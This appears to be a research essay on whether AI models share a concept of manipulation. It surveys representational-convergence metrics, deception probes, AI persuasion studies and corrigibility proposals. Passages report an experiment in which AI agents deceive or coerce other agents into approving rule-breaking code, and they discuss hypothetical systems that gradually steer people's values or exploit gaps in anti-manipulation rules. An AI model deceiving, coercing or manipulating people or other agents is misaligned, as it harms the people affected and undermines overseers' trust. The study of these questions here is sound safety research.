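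The main explanation proposed for convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A system that only has to predict what a shopper will buy could represent an adviser's words in many different ways. Fewer of those ways will work if it also has to predict whom the shopper will trust and what they will regret. But these tasks favor representing whatever affects trust and regret, which may not match what people call manipulation.

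### Comparing neighbours

Huh and colleagues got the 0.16 by checking whether the same items are closest to each other in two models' representations. Suppose two models each process five things an adviser might say to a shopper. Real models represent each item with hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these two use only one.

| What the adviser says | Position in model 1 | Nearest item in model 1 | Position in model 2 | Nearest item in model 2 |
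|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about the price | 0 | Flattery | 0 | Flattery |
| Insincere flattery | 1 | Lie | 1 | Lie |
| An open guilt trip | 4 | Pig stories | 3 | Flattery |
| True stories about pigs | 6 | Guilt trip | 8 | Closed shop |
| News that the shop is closed | 9 | Pig stories | 9 | Pig stories |

The two models have the same nearest item in three cases out of five, so their neighbour overlap is 0.6. If model 2's neighbours were random, they would match one time in four, for a score of 0.25. Studies of real models typically compare the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, where the chance score is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 in such a study is therefore well above chance, even though most of the neighbours differ.

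This measure doesn't depend on exact distances. The closed shop is three units from the pig stories in model 1 and one unit away in model 2, but it still counts as a match. The measure also doesn't show where a boundary falls. In model 2, the widest gap is between the guilt trip and the pig stories, which groups the stories with the honest news. In model 1, the stories are closest to the guilt trip. Even if the models agreed on every neighbour, someone could still draw the line around manipulation in a different place in each.

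### What remains after a correction for chance

Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, near or far. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that two features of large models can inflate such scores. First, large models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which makes unrelated representations look more similar. Second, they have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 40 layers each offer 1,600 pairs, so the best match partly reflects luck.

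To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times to get a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. This resembles the chance correction for human raters, but it subtracts an unusually high chance score instead of an average one.

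They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded in February 2026 that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but that there is little evidence of agreement on the overall arrangement.

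*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares small regions and ignores distances, whereas CKA compares the whole arrangement and depends on distances. The paper adds a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two trees share. In the toy example, both models place the five items in the same order, so their trees are identical and score 1, although their neighbour overlap is only 0.6.

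You and colleagues then made the measures stricter by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls as the two distances diverge:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / τ)

The smaller τ is, the more closely distances must match. If one distance is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 when τ is 1 and practically zero when τ is 0.01. Across vision and language models, the versions of the measure that ignored distances still showed convergence after calibration, both for neighbours and for whole trees. As τ decreased, scores fell and varied less with model ability. So models may agree on which things are related across the whole arrangement, but not on how closely they are related.

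Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). A spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already shows.

They also argued that calibration can remove a trend, because the chance score for the best match over all layers rises as representations become more complex. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a chance threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the network,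 the trend kept its direction. They conclude that the calibrated results leave open whether models converge on the whole arrangement.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

For a concept with a disputed boundary, like manipulation, it matters how fine the shared distinctions are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model with a language model by measuring the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours. The overlap fell from 0.135 when the neighbours came from a set of 1,024 items to 0.008 when they came from a set of 15 million.

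In the small set, both models might match a picture of a car with the only other car available. A larger set contains many cars, so the vision model might choose one photographed from the same angle while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Stronger language models and fuller captions didn't close the gap.

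Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to keeping the number of neighbours fixed, since ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed fairly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. But this doesn't restore the evidence that the models agree on details, because using more neighbours makes the test coarser again.

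A model needs only a broad distinction to separate advice from recipes. It needs a much finer one to tell apart a friend who tells you the pig stories because they moved her and an adviser who chose them because they would work on you. The fall in overlap suggests that very different learners may not share this finer distinction. Two language models may be more likely to share it, since overlap remained stable as the set grew for pairs of models that processed the same kind of input.

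Models may also agree less about rare cases. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how language models and other text models represent common English words, and found more alignment for words that people use more often. Their results suggest that the noise in a representation shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. They propose that models align because each item has a small set of attributes that all the models represent. This fits the idea that learners could share components like falsehood and concealment, but it doesn't determine which combinations they would call manipulation.

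### Similarity without training

High similarity needn't come from anything the models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, with its main comparisons based on 14 of the models. Untrained networks with random settings had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

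Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike. The CKA figures aren't corrected for chance, so on their own they would be weak evidence for this, but neighbour overlap is much less affected by chance. Untrained networks have no concepts, so if two of them can score 0.864, a high score between trained models doesn't show that they share a concept such as manipulation.

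The similarity also depended on which layers the researchers compared. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The CKA between models was 0.875 for the layers before that point and 0.274 for the layers after it. So the models processed the problems in similar ways but diverged as they produced answers. If the same holds for conversations, two models might represent the adviser's words similarly and still judge the adviser differently.

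A probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's internal numbers. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether one model's answers were correct, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the problems chosen. Information can therefore be present in several models and have little effect on what they do.

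### Why an average can hide a disputed boundary

Similarity scores average over many inputs, most of which have nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose two models process 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are disputed cases like the pig stories. Their neighbour overlap is 0.9 on the other 9,800 and zero on the disputed ones. The average is

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.88

If they had agreed as well on the disputed cases as on the rest, the average would have been 0.90. Complete disagreement on those cases, which matter most here, would hardly affect the score.

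Researchers also have to decide what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs both when you see a dog and when you see a horse in bad light, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether it represents only dogs or also badly lit horses. Similarly, a pattern that appears in several models during manipulative conversations could represent manipulation, hostile language or the likelihood that somebody will complain. Landau and Keren think researchers need to know what the rest of the system does with the pattern. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

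### Moral concepts and deception inside models

Some researchers have looked for particular evaluative concepts instead of measuring overall similarity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on language models, one for each moral category in a psychological theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The signals they found were distinct but not independent, and the relationships between them were consistent across model designs and sizes.

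That is some evidence that models share evaluative concepts, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the relationships reflected statistics of the training text. The study also found no sign of a division that the psychological theory predicts, although its test was too weak to rule the division out. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, concludes that models encode moral concepts in a way that matches human judgement. Both studies examined models trained on human writing.

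The evidence closest to manipulation is about deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained to detect deception in one family of models also detected it in another, even when the researchers changed the language or the way they got the model to lie. If this result holds up, it suggests that different models have similar internal representations of at least one component of manipulation.

But it is hard to know what deception probes detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined a dataset in which between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples may have contained no deception, because the model had answered correctly despite instructions to deceive. The probe scored just as well on these examples as on successful lies, so it seems to have detected the effect of the instructions. A probe that transfers between models could be detecting a similar effect in each,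 and changing the wording of the instructions wouldn't rule that out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in which probes for truth stopped working on negated sentences.

The best-measured probe transfers are between closely related models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models, then used them unchanged on two successors of each. Performance hardly changed, even though the direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes also did much better than a text-only classifier on a test whose safe requests deliberately include alarming words. But the successors started from the original models, so they inherited this representation rather than converging on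 it independently.

No one seems to have published a test of whether different models share an internal representation of manipulation. The results on morality and deception make it more plausible that models trained on human text would share one, but they don't show that its boundary would be the same in disputed cases.

### How to test for a shared boundary

Researchers could adapt these methods to test manipulation directly. They would start with several models and give each the same fitting set of labelled conversations, containing obvious lies and honest advice. The honest conversations should include plenty of emotional and accusing language, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising tone. For each model, the researchers would fit a probe that multiplies the representation x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and labels the conversation manipulative if the result is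 above zero:

score = w · x + b

The next step is to match the models' representations. The researchers would show both models the same ordinary passages, with no attempts at influence in them, and fit a map M that turns model 2's representation of a passage, y, into model 1's. They could then apply model 1's probe to model 2:

score = w · (My) + b

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests probes transferred between models in this way, comparing each with the receiving model's own probe. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) gives a method for matching layers between models and uses it to transfer a probe for false statements a model has made up. Researchers using such a map should first check that it can transfer a probe for something uncontroversial, such as the topic of a conversation. *Transferring Linear Features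 Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that even between two small models from one family, transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly for identifying programming code and languages.

The most informative step is to compare the probes' outputs on cases unlike the examples used to fit them, such as open guilt trips, pension defaults and the pig stories. Every probe should detect more lies, because the researchers trained it to do so. The new cases would show whether the models extend the distinction in the same way. Repeating the procedure on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from wording and architecture alone.

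| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Each model's own probe gives the same verdicts on the new cases, and carried probes do too | The models share a boundary, though it may come from shared text |
| The probes agree on new kinds of lie but not on guilt trips or pig stories | The models share a concept of deception but not one of manipulation |
| Each model's own probe gives the same verdicts, but carried probes fail | The models extend the labels alike, but the map doesn't match their representations well enough |
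| The probes agree, but removing what they detect doesn't change the models' other predictions | The models contain the information without using it |
| The probes disagree about most of the new cases | The models draw different boundaries, or the probes have detected different side effects |

To interpret the last result, the researchers could fit several probes to one model, each on a different half of the labelled conversations. If these probes disagree as much as probes from different models do, the labels haven't determined a single boundary, and the disagreement across models isn't evidence that the models differ.

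A close match between two models' representations doesn't guarantee that one model can use the other's, so researchers need to test separately whether a model uses the information. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped one small model's representations onto another's with a similarity of about 0.97. But inserting the translated representations into the second model while it answered questions didn't improve its answers. For manipulation, researchers could remove the information that the probe uses and check whether the model gets worse at predicting that a customer will feel betrayed.

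### Ruling out shared text

Even complete agreement between models could come from human writing they were all trained on. Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlapping datasets and tasks make models more similar.

Removing the word "manipulation" from one model's training data wouldn't remove the concept, because novels show how people react when they discover that a friend has used them. Training two models on different languages would make their datasets somewhat more independent, but translated books would still connect them, and both datasets would still come from people.

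A stronger test would include agents that had learned only by dealing with each other in a simulated market, with no human text. They could send messages, conceal what they knew, and learn which other agents to trust. Researchers could record each episode as a log for the agents and describe it in text for a language model, which would give matched pairs like the pictures and captions. They would then fit probes to the internal representations of both the agents and the language model, using only episodes with false messages, and test the probes on episodes where an agent selected true messages to steer another's choice.

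If the probes agreed there, shared training text couldn't explain the agreement, although the researchers would have to make sure the descriptions didn't give away the answer. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the agents in the market might never have had a reason to care how others chose their messages. The researchers would therefore need to include agents that do better when they can tell selected messages from ordinary ones.

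## Whether the boundary can be extended beyond human situations

Two minds could agree about every familiar case of manipulation and still disagree about an unfamiliar one. A con artist who sells you a worthless investment hides what he is doing, rushes you so that you can't think properly, costs you money and leaves you regretting the deal. Concealment, bypassed reason, harm and later regret often occur together in human life, so people rarely have to decide which of them makes an act manipulative.

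Suppose a learner has seen only cases with all four features, which people call manipulation, and cases with none, which they don't. There are 2^4 = 16 combinations of the four features, and the learner knows the right label for two of them. It could label the other 14 in

2^14 = 16,384

different ways without contradicting anything it has seen. People have more to go on than this learner, because real life contains some mixed cases, such as open guilt trips. But those are the cases on which philosophers' definitions disagree.

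### How a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this problem model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a model splinters when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept past that point.

In Armstrong's toy example, a system earns rewards for pictures of smiling people. These pictures all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". The system has no reason to distinguish the expression from the word until it learns to change the text. It can then write "happy" across an unsmiling face, and its past rewards don't determine whether that picture is good. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer occur together and to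 generate several candidates for what its goal might mean.

Which candidates are worth considering depends on what the system sees next. Armstrong describes a task in which every picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work for sorting the pictures. The distinction between top and bottom is useful if the system then sees many pictures of a zero above a one, but it needs a different distinction if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match.

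Two learners could start with the same human examples of manipulation and end up with different candidate concepts, depending on the new cases they meet. One that meets truthful advisers who are very good at steering people would have to separate deception from steering, while one that meets people who have agreed to a change in their preferences would have to separate consent from the use of reason.

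Some concepts have only one plausible successor. Armstrong thinks this is true of the Newtonian concepts that physicists had to revise for relativity. But even temperature, a favourite example of a natural abstraction, split into two concepts when people learned more. One is the quantity that physicists define, and the other is the feeling of being hot or cold. Only the first is a good candidate for a concept that every mind would share.

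Moral concepts can also survive extrapolation. Armstrong considers the path from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women a successful extrapolation, even though its writers didn't intend this. He doesn't believe that human values have a true essence to be discovered, and he concludes that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will work or that it will fail.

### Three cases that separate the features

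The table shows what happens to the four features in three situations that people have little or no experience of.

| Feature | A truthful adviser that predicts every response | Editing preferences with consent | One AI agent influencing another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Only of how it chose its words, which it could disclose | None | Possible |
| Bypassed reason | Not obviously, since it gives you true information to think about | Yes, completely | Unclear what would count |
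| Harm to the target | Depends on what is good for you | Perhaps none | Perhaps only to the people the target works for |
| Later regret | Unlikely, because the adviser can foresee and avoid it | Unlikely, because the edit can remove it | May not apply |

The first case is the shopping adviser with its abilities pushed to the limit. It never lies, but it can predict with certainty what a customer will do after hearing any true statement it could make. The pig stories are one of many things it could tell the customer, and it can choose whichever will shape the customer as it intends.

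No existing system can do this, but recent evidence makes the case less remote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

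The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity.

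The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that AI can already change minds more effectively than experts by supplying a lot of information quickly. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared, so the systems don't seem to have won by predicting their listeners unusually well. The average shift was about 13 points out of 100, which is still far from choosing a person's conclusion in advance. The study also doesn't show that the AI systems manipulated anyone, because a persuader can move people a long way with good arguments.

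The second case is a procedure that directly changes what you want, as in k polym's example of coming to enjoy salads more than burgers. If you agree to the procedure, nobody has hidden anything from you or tricked you, and you may be healthier afterwards. Yet the change bypasses your reason. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence would say this isn't manipulation, while someone who defines it as bypassing reason would have to say it is, or explain why consent makes the difference.

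Editing preferences also removes a check that people rely on. When a friend's advice turns out badly, your complaints are evidence that something was wrong with it. An edit can remove the preference that would have made you complain. It could also make you more willing to accept the next edit, so that your consent to the tenth would depend on the first nine.

### Influence between AI agents

In the third case, neither party is human. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get other agents to do things they would otherwise refuse. In three of the five environments, one agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion.

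Smith and colleagues had to define deception and coercion for targets that may have no feelings. Deception carries over easily, because it means giving the target false information, and a grader can check a statement against the documents in the scenario. Coercion was harder to define, because it involves threats and harm, and an AI agent may not experience harm. Instead of suffering, they used threats to things an agent depends on, which were its tasks, the tools it needs and its performance scores. In some versions, the threat was to a named human instead.

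The table gives the average increase in approvals across the three environments, in percentage points.

| Method | When the agent attempted it and followed its instructions | Whenever the researchers told the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Part of each increase may come from persistence, since an agent trying to influence the target could continue after a rejection, while the conversations in the comparison runs ended at the target's first decision. The figures for coercion are also hard to interpret, because targets never cited the threats as their reason for approving.

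The study's three categories are persuasion, deception and coercion, with no separate category for manipulation. It counts arguments, framings and social pressure as persuasion, provided that the influencer uses no lies or threats. By this standard, an agent that got another to approve bad code by nagging it, or by selecting true facts, would have persuaded it. The researchers could extend deception and coercion to a new kind of target without much trouble, but they counted the disputed cases between honest argument and force as persuasion. This fits the guess that the components of manipulation extend beyond human situations more easily than the boundary people draw around them.

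It also isn't clear whom the influence wrongs. If a reviewing agent approves dangerous code because another agent pressured it to, the harm falls on the people who use the code. You could describe this entirely as the reviewer failing to do its job. A learner that knew manipulation only from such cases might reasonably think of it as a security problem.

### Why a list of forbidden methods isn't enough

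Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that listing the methods people object to, such as threats, lies and emotional abuse, may not be enough to deal with unfamiliar cases. He imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could influence the will without doing any of these things, by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It seems better to pick a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire what matters to him and pick pictures relevant to that.

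Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet also has to choose between the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, and as he wrongly remembers being.

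Armstrong points out that even if an AI system learned to avoid every method on the list, this would achieve nothing if it could still convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. He concludes that you have to judge such a system by comparing what it makes people believe and value with what they ought to have ended up believing and valuing. The system then has to do most of the work of figuring out human values, though it may only need to find a range of acceptable results.

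Results alone also can't show whether someone was manipulated, because the same result can come about with or without manipulation. You might dislike sausages whether or not someone manipulated you into it. A commenter on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a post about which safety properties an AI system's goals could include, asks how anyone could look at the physical universe in 100 years and tell whether somebody had manipulated him in 2032. So a rule for new cases has to compare what happens to you with something else, such as what would have happened otherwise or what you would have agreed to.

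### What you would have valued anyway

In the discussion beneath *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms defends a stopgap that penalises an AI system for making your values different from what they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty does not apply to changes in your plans.

The rule therefore forbids the predicting adviser's pig stories, though Harms makes an exception for stories needed to counteract some other pressure and so bring you closer to where you would have been. The rule's usual weakness, that it permits lies about prices, doesn't matter here because this adviser never lies.

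The adviser can still steer you by changing your plans. It might tell you that there is a traffic jam on the way to the butcher, that the fishmonger has a sale, and that your neighbour is cooking a vegetable curry tonight. All of this is true, and none of it changes your values. If the adviser can predict which facts will keep you away from sausages each week, you may never eat one again, even though you like them as much as ever.

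The rule also forbids changes you might welcome. Harms admits that it discourages a system from talking about the history of philosophy, since that could change what someone cares about. The rule also treats the world without the AI system as neutral. If a sausage company's advertisements would have made you care less about pigs, that change is part of the baseline, and the system has to leave it alone. In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that shifts in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries may have changed people's values, in ways they never endorsed, more than AI will.

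A learner could apply this rule without deciding whether your values are good. But it would have to know what they are, how they would have developed, and how to distinguish them from your plans.

### What you would conclude after reflection

Byrnes also considers a test that compares you with an ideal version of yourself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this test, the adviser counsels you if it moves you towards that person's conclusions and manipulates you if it moves you away from them. The pig stories are then fine if your ideal self would care more about pigs, whatever you think of them today.

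Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but asks whether infinite time would drive a person mad and how many people would end up with true beliefs even under ideal conditions. If the campaigner and the farmer would still disagree after endless reflection, the adviser should tell the stories to one and withhold them from the other. Another participant agrees that ideal reflection would distinguish help from manipulation if it had a definite result, but doubts that it has one, because people have contradictory desires.

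Even if the result were definite, this rule would give the adviser a lot of power. You can't check what your ideal self would say, so you would have to take the adviser's word for it. The rule also doesn't limit the adviser's methods. An adviser that was sure you would eventually come to care about pigs could tell you a story you couldn't resist tomorrow and claim it was only giving advice.

*The limits of corrigibility* argues that an AI system that knew your true values could simply act on them, and wouldn't need a separate rule against manipulation. Drawing the boundary around manipulation then becomes part of the much larger problem of working out what people should want.

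### Whether you trust the change

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposes asking whether you regard a change of mind as legitimate. He starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for how people should treat their own future opinions. In its standard form, it says that

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

If you found out what probability you would later give a claim, you should give it that probability now, normally because you expect to know more later. Demski notes well-known exceptions, such as when you expect to forget something, get drunk or have somebody undermine your sense of what is real. He calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects this principle and illegitimate otherwise.

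This test works quite well on the predicting adviser when the question is factual. Suppose you give a 40% chance that the farms supplying your shop treat pigs badly, and that a convinced version of you would put it at about 90%. One adviser convinces 95% of people when the claim is true and 10% when it is false. If you learned that it was going to convince you, the probability that the claim is true would be

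(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10) ≈ 86%

That is close to your later opinion, so you could reasonably trust that opinion. A second adviser can always find true stories about the worst farms, and it convinces 95% of people whether the claim is true or false. The same calculation gives 40%, your starting belief. Your future confidence would not be evidence about the farms, even though every story was true.

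The principle is harder to use when the stories change how much you care about pigs, because your later self may have no fact to be right about. Demski applies the same idea to preferences. Many people don't want to try heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. They judge this beforehand, so their enthusiasm afterwards doesn't count.

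Demski says he has only introduced a term, and he expects the full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. Byrnes agrees that "legitimacy" is a better term than "manipulation" for people's tangled wishes about how to learn from AI, but doesn't think it gives a True Name.

Demski suggests a way to train AI without spelling those wishes out. Researchers would choose a slow process of changing one's mind that people trust, then train a fast AI system to predict where it leads. They wouldn't need to know the right answers, only how people's opinions change over time. But if the training data included the wrong kind of change, the system would learn to reproduce it. So compared with ideal reflection, this rule requires knowing less about what you value and much more about which influences you trust.

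### A vote among your future selves

Another proposal, from an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, lets your possible future selves judge an AI system's actions. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, who claims only low confidence in the summary, the AI system considers each possible action and the future versions of you it would produce. It takes an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve of it. In this summary, they can ask an honest AI system about any matter that has a clear answer, and you can exclude versions of yourself that have gone mad.

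Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The version of you who sees it will approve. But most of your possible future selves never see it. They ask what that future looks like, learn that it is full of paperclips, and vote against it, so the system doesn't show you the advertisement.

The proposal also deals with an adviser that controls the order of your experiences. Suppose again that the first story changes your concern for pigs by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on, and that each change is equally likely to go up or down. After three stories, there are eight equally likely results:

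−7/8, −5/8, −3/8, −1/8, +1/8, +3/8, +5/8, +7/8

Their average is zero, which is your present view. With more stories, the results spread evenly between −1 and +1, but the average stays the same. An adviser that chose five pig stories followed by five farmer stories would leave you at about +0.94. About 97% of your possible future selves would care less about pigs than that and would presumably object to this order. The adviser's ability to predict you gives it little power here, because all the people it could have turned you into have a vote.

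The result changes if the options aren't symmetrical. Suppose one powerful experience would raise your concern for pigs by 1, and nothing would lower it. If half of your possible future selves have had the experience, the average change is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5

The average is 0.1 if 10% have had it and 0.9 if 90% have. The commenter suggests the odds might be low if the experience is complicated to create, or high if it is complicated to avoid. The result also depends on how you combine the votes. If the majority decides, odds of 60% would move you by the full 1, while odds of 40% wouldn't move you at all.

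The stories don't determine the odds, so somebody has to choose them. A lack of equally powerful stories about farmers might be evidence that you ought to care more about pigs, or it might just mean that suffering animals make better stories than struggling farmers. Another participant in the discussion, who favours combining many possible futures in this way, accepts that people's values have to determine which futures count.

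The commenter suspects the proposal would produce terrible results with extremely capable systems if you only ever deferred to future humans. It might work in practice because you could hand your vote to a trustworthy AI system before then. But the honest answers the proposal relies on may not cover the hardest cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* aims for good answers only to fairly straightforward questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a sensor. It sets aside model splintering, which it calls the "other half" of the problem of translating between an AI system's concepts and ours. Your future selves could find out which stories the adviser chose and why, but probably not whether choosing them was manipulation.

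### Asking the person now

The simplest rule is to let you decide what counts as manipulation. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, suggests telling an AI system not to influence you in any way you would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so you can judge them. The predicting adviser would say, "I have some true stories about pigs, and I expect them to put you off sausages. Do you want to hear them?" A commenter on *The limits of corrigibility* would go further and have the system list the ways it could convince you, then ask which you would endorse.

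This rule needs the least knowledge of your values, because you make the judgment. But the system still needs to know which cases you would want to hear about, and it has to choose how to phrase the question. A commenter on *Simplifying Corrigibility* recommends asking the system to say what it understands manipulation to be, then agreeing on a definition with it. The reply is that this relies on instructions to fix any problem with how the system follows instructions, and that a system could follow instructions in general while ignoring the particular ones that would change its goal.

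The pink ponies come from an exchange about this rule. Herd said that a system that wanted to avoid manipulating people, but was also somewhat fond of pink ponies, might produce a future with a little manipulation and a lot of ponies. The commenter expected the manipulation to be severe. He feared that such a system would find a way of talking to him that he wouldn't recognise as manipulation.

Herd replied that if an honest system persuades you to want ponies, then ponies are probably one of many futures you would like. He thought it contradictory to suppose a system could lead you to a future you now find repugnant without ever manipulating you by your own standards. It would have to tell you that it planned to keep making ponies look attractive, and you could tell it to stop.

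Whether this is a contradiction depends on when you apply the standards. Suppose your enthusiasm for a world of ponies starts at 0 out of 100, and that today you would find anything above 20 repugnant. Each conversation raises it by 1, and you never object to a conversation that changes it by less than 2. After 100 conversations your enthusiasm is at 100, and you have approved every step. If the system had to show you the whole path at the start, you would stop it then. Herd is right about that version of the rule, but asking you about one conversation at a time doesn't protect you.

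The predicting adviser could show you the whole path, since it knows where its conversations will lead. The rule could require it to say, "If we carry on like this, you will want a world full of ponies by next year." The objector worries that the system would steer you away from asking, and suggests that it could also commit itself in advance to a course that made the honest answer sound harmless. Herd replies that a system with the right motives wouldn't try, so they agree that the rule is only as good as the system's willingness to apply it. A system that tried to satisfy the letter of the rule would search for gaps in it, much as attackers search for pictures that fool an image classifier.

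Christiano defends a similar test in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. He would ask the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop, and if it lies, it has to keep the lie consistent under further questions. Armstrong answers that the valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Another commenter imagines a system that openly offers to go through the arguments for and against some moral view, but sincerely overrates one kind of argument. You could question it freely and still end up with a mistaken view that nobody meant to give you.

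The same commenter asks whose answer should count after you have changed. Christiano says the current person's should, because he thinks that only then would a system that starts out slightly wrong tend to be corrected. But he accepts that the system can then influence your current views, and he aims only for it to do so in the way you want.

### Where the rules disagree

All five rules allow the adviser to tell you that the shop is closed, at least in ordinary circumstances. They differ over the pig stories, most clearly for two kinds of shopper. The first refuses to hear the stories but would care more about pigs after ideal reflection. The second agrees to hear them but would keep the same values after ideal reflection.

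| Rule | First shopper | Second shopper | What the adviser has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values had the AI done nothing | Forbids the stories | Forbids the stories | Your values, and how they would have developed |
| Ideal reflection | Allows them | Forbids them | What you would value in the end |
| Legitimacy | Probably forbids them | Allows them if the shopper trusts views formed this way | Which ways of changing your mind you trust |
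| Future selves | Depends on the odds and the voting method | Depends on the odds and the voting method | How your possible future selves would judge, and how much each one counts |
| Asking now | Forbids them | Allows them | When to ask, and how to ask fairly |

Asking the shoppers and working out what they would think after ideal reflection give opposite answers in both cases. More information about the stories wouldn't show which answer is right, because each rule relies on the judgement of a different version of the same person. A learner that modelled people perfectly could work out what each rule implies and still have no reason to prefer one. People would have to tell it which version counts, and they disagree about that.

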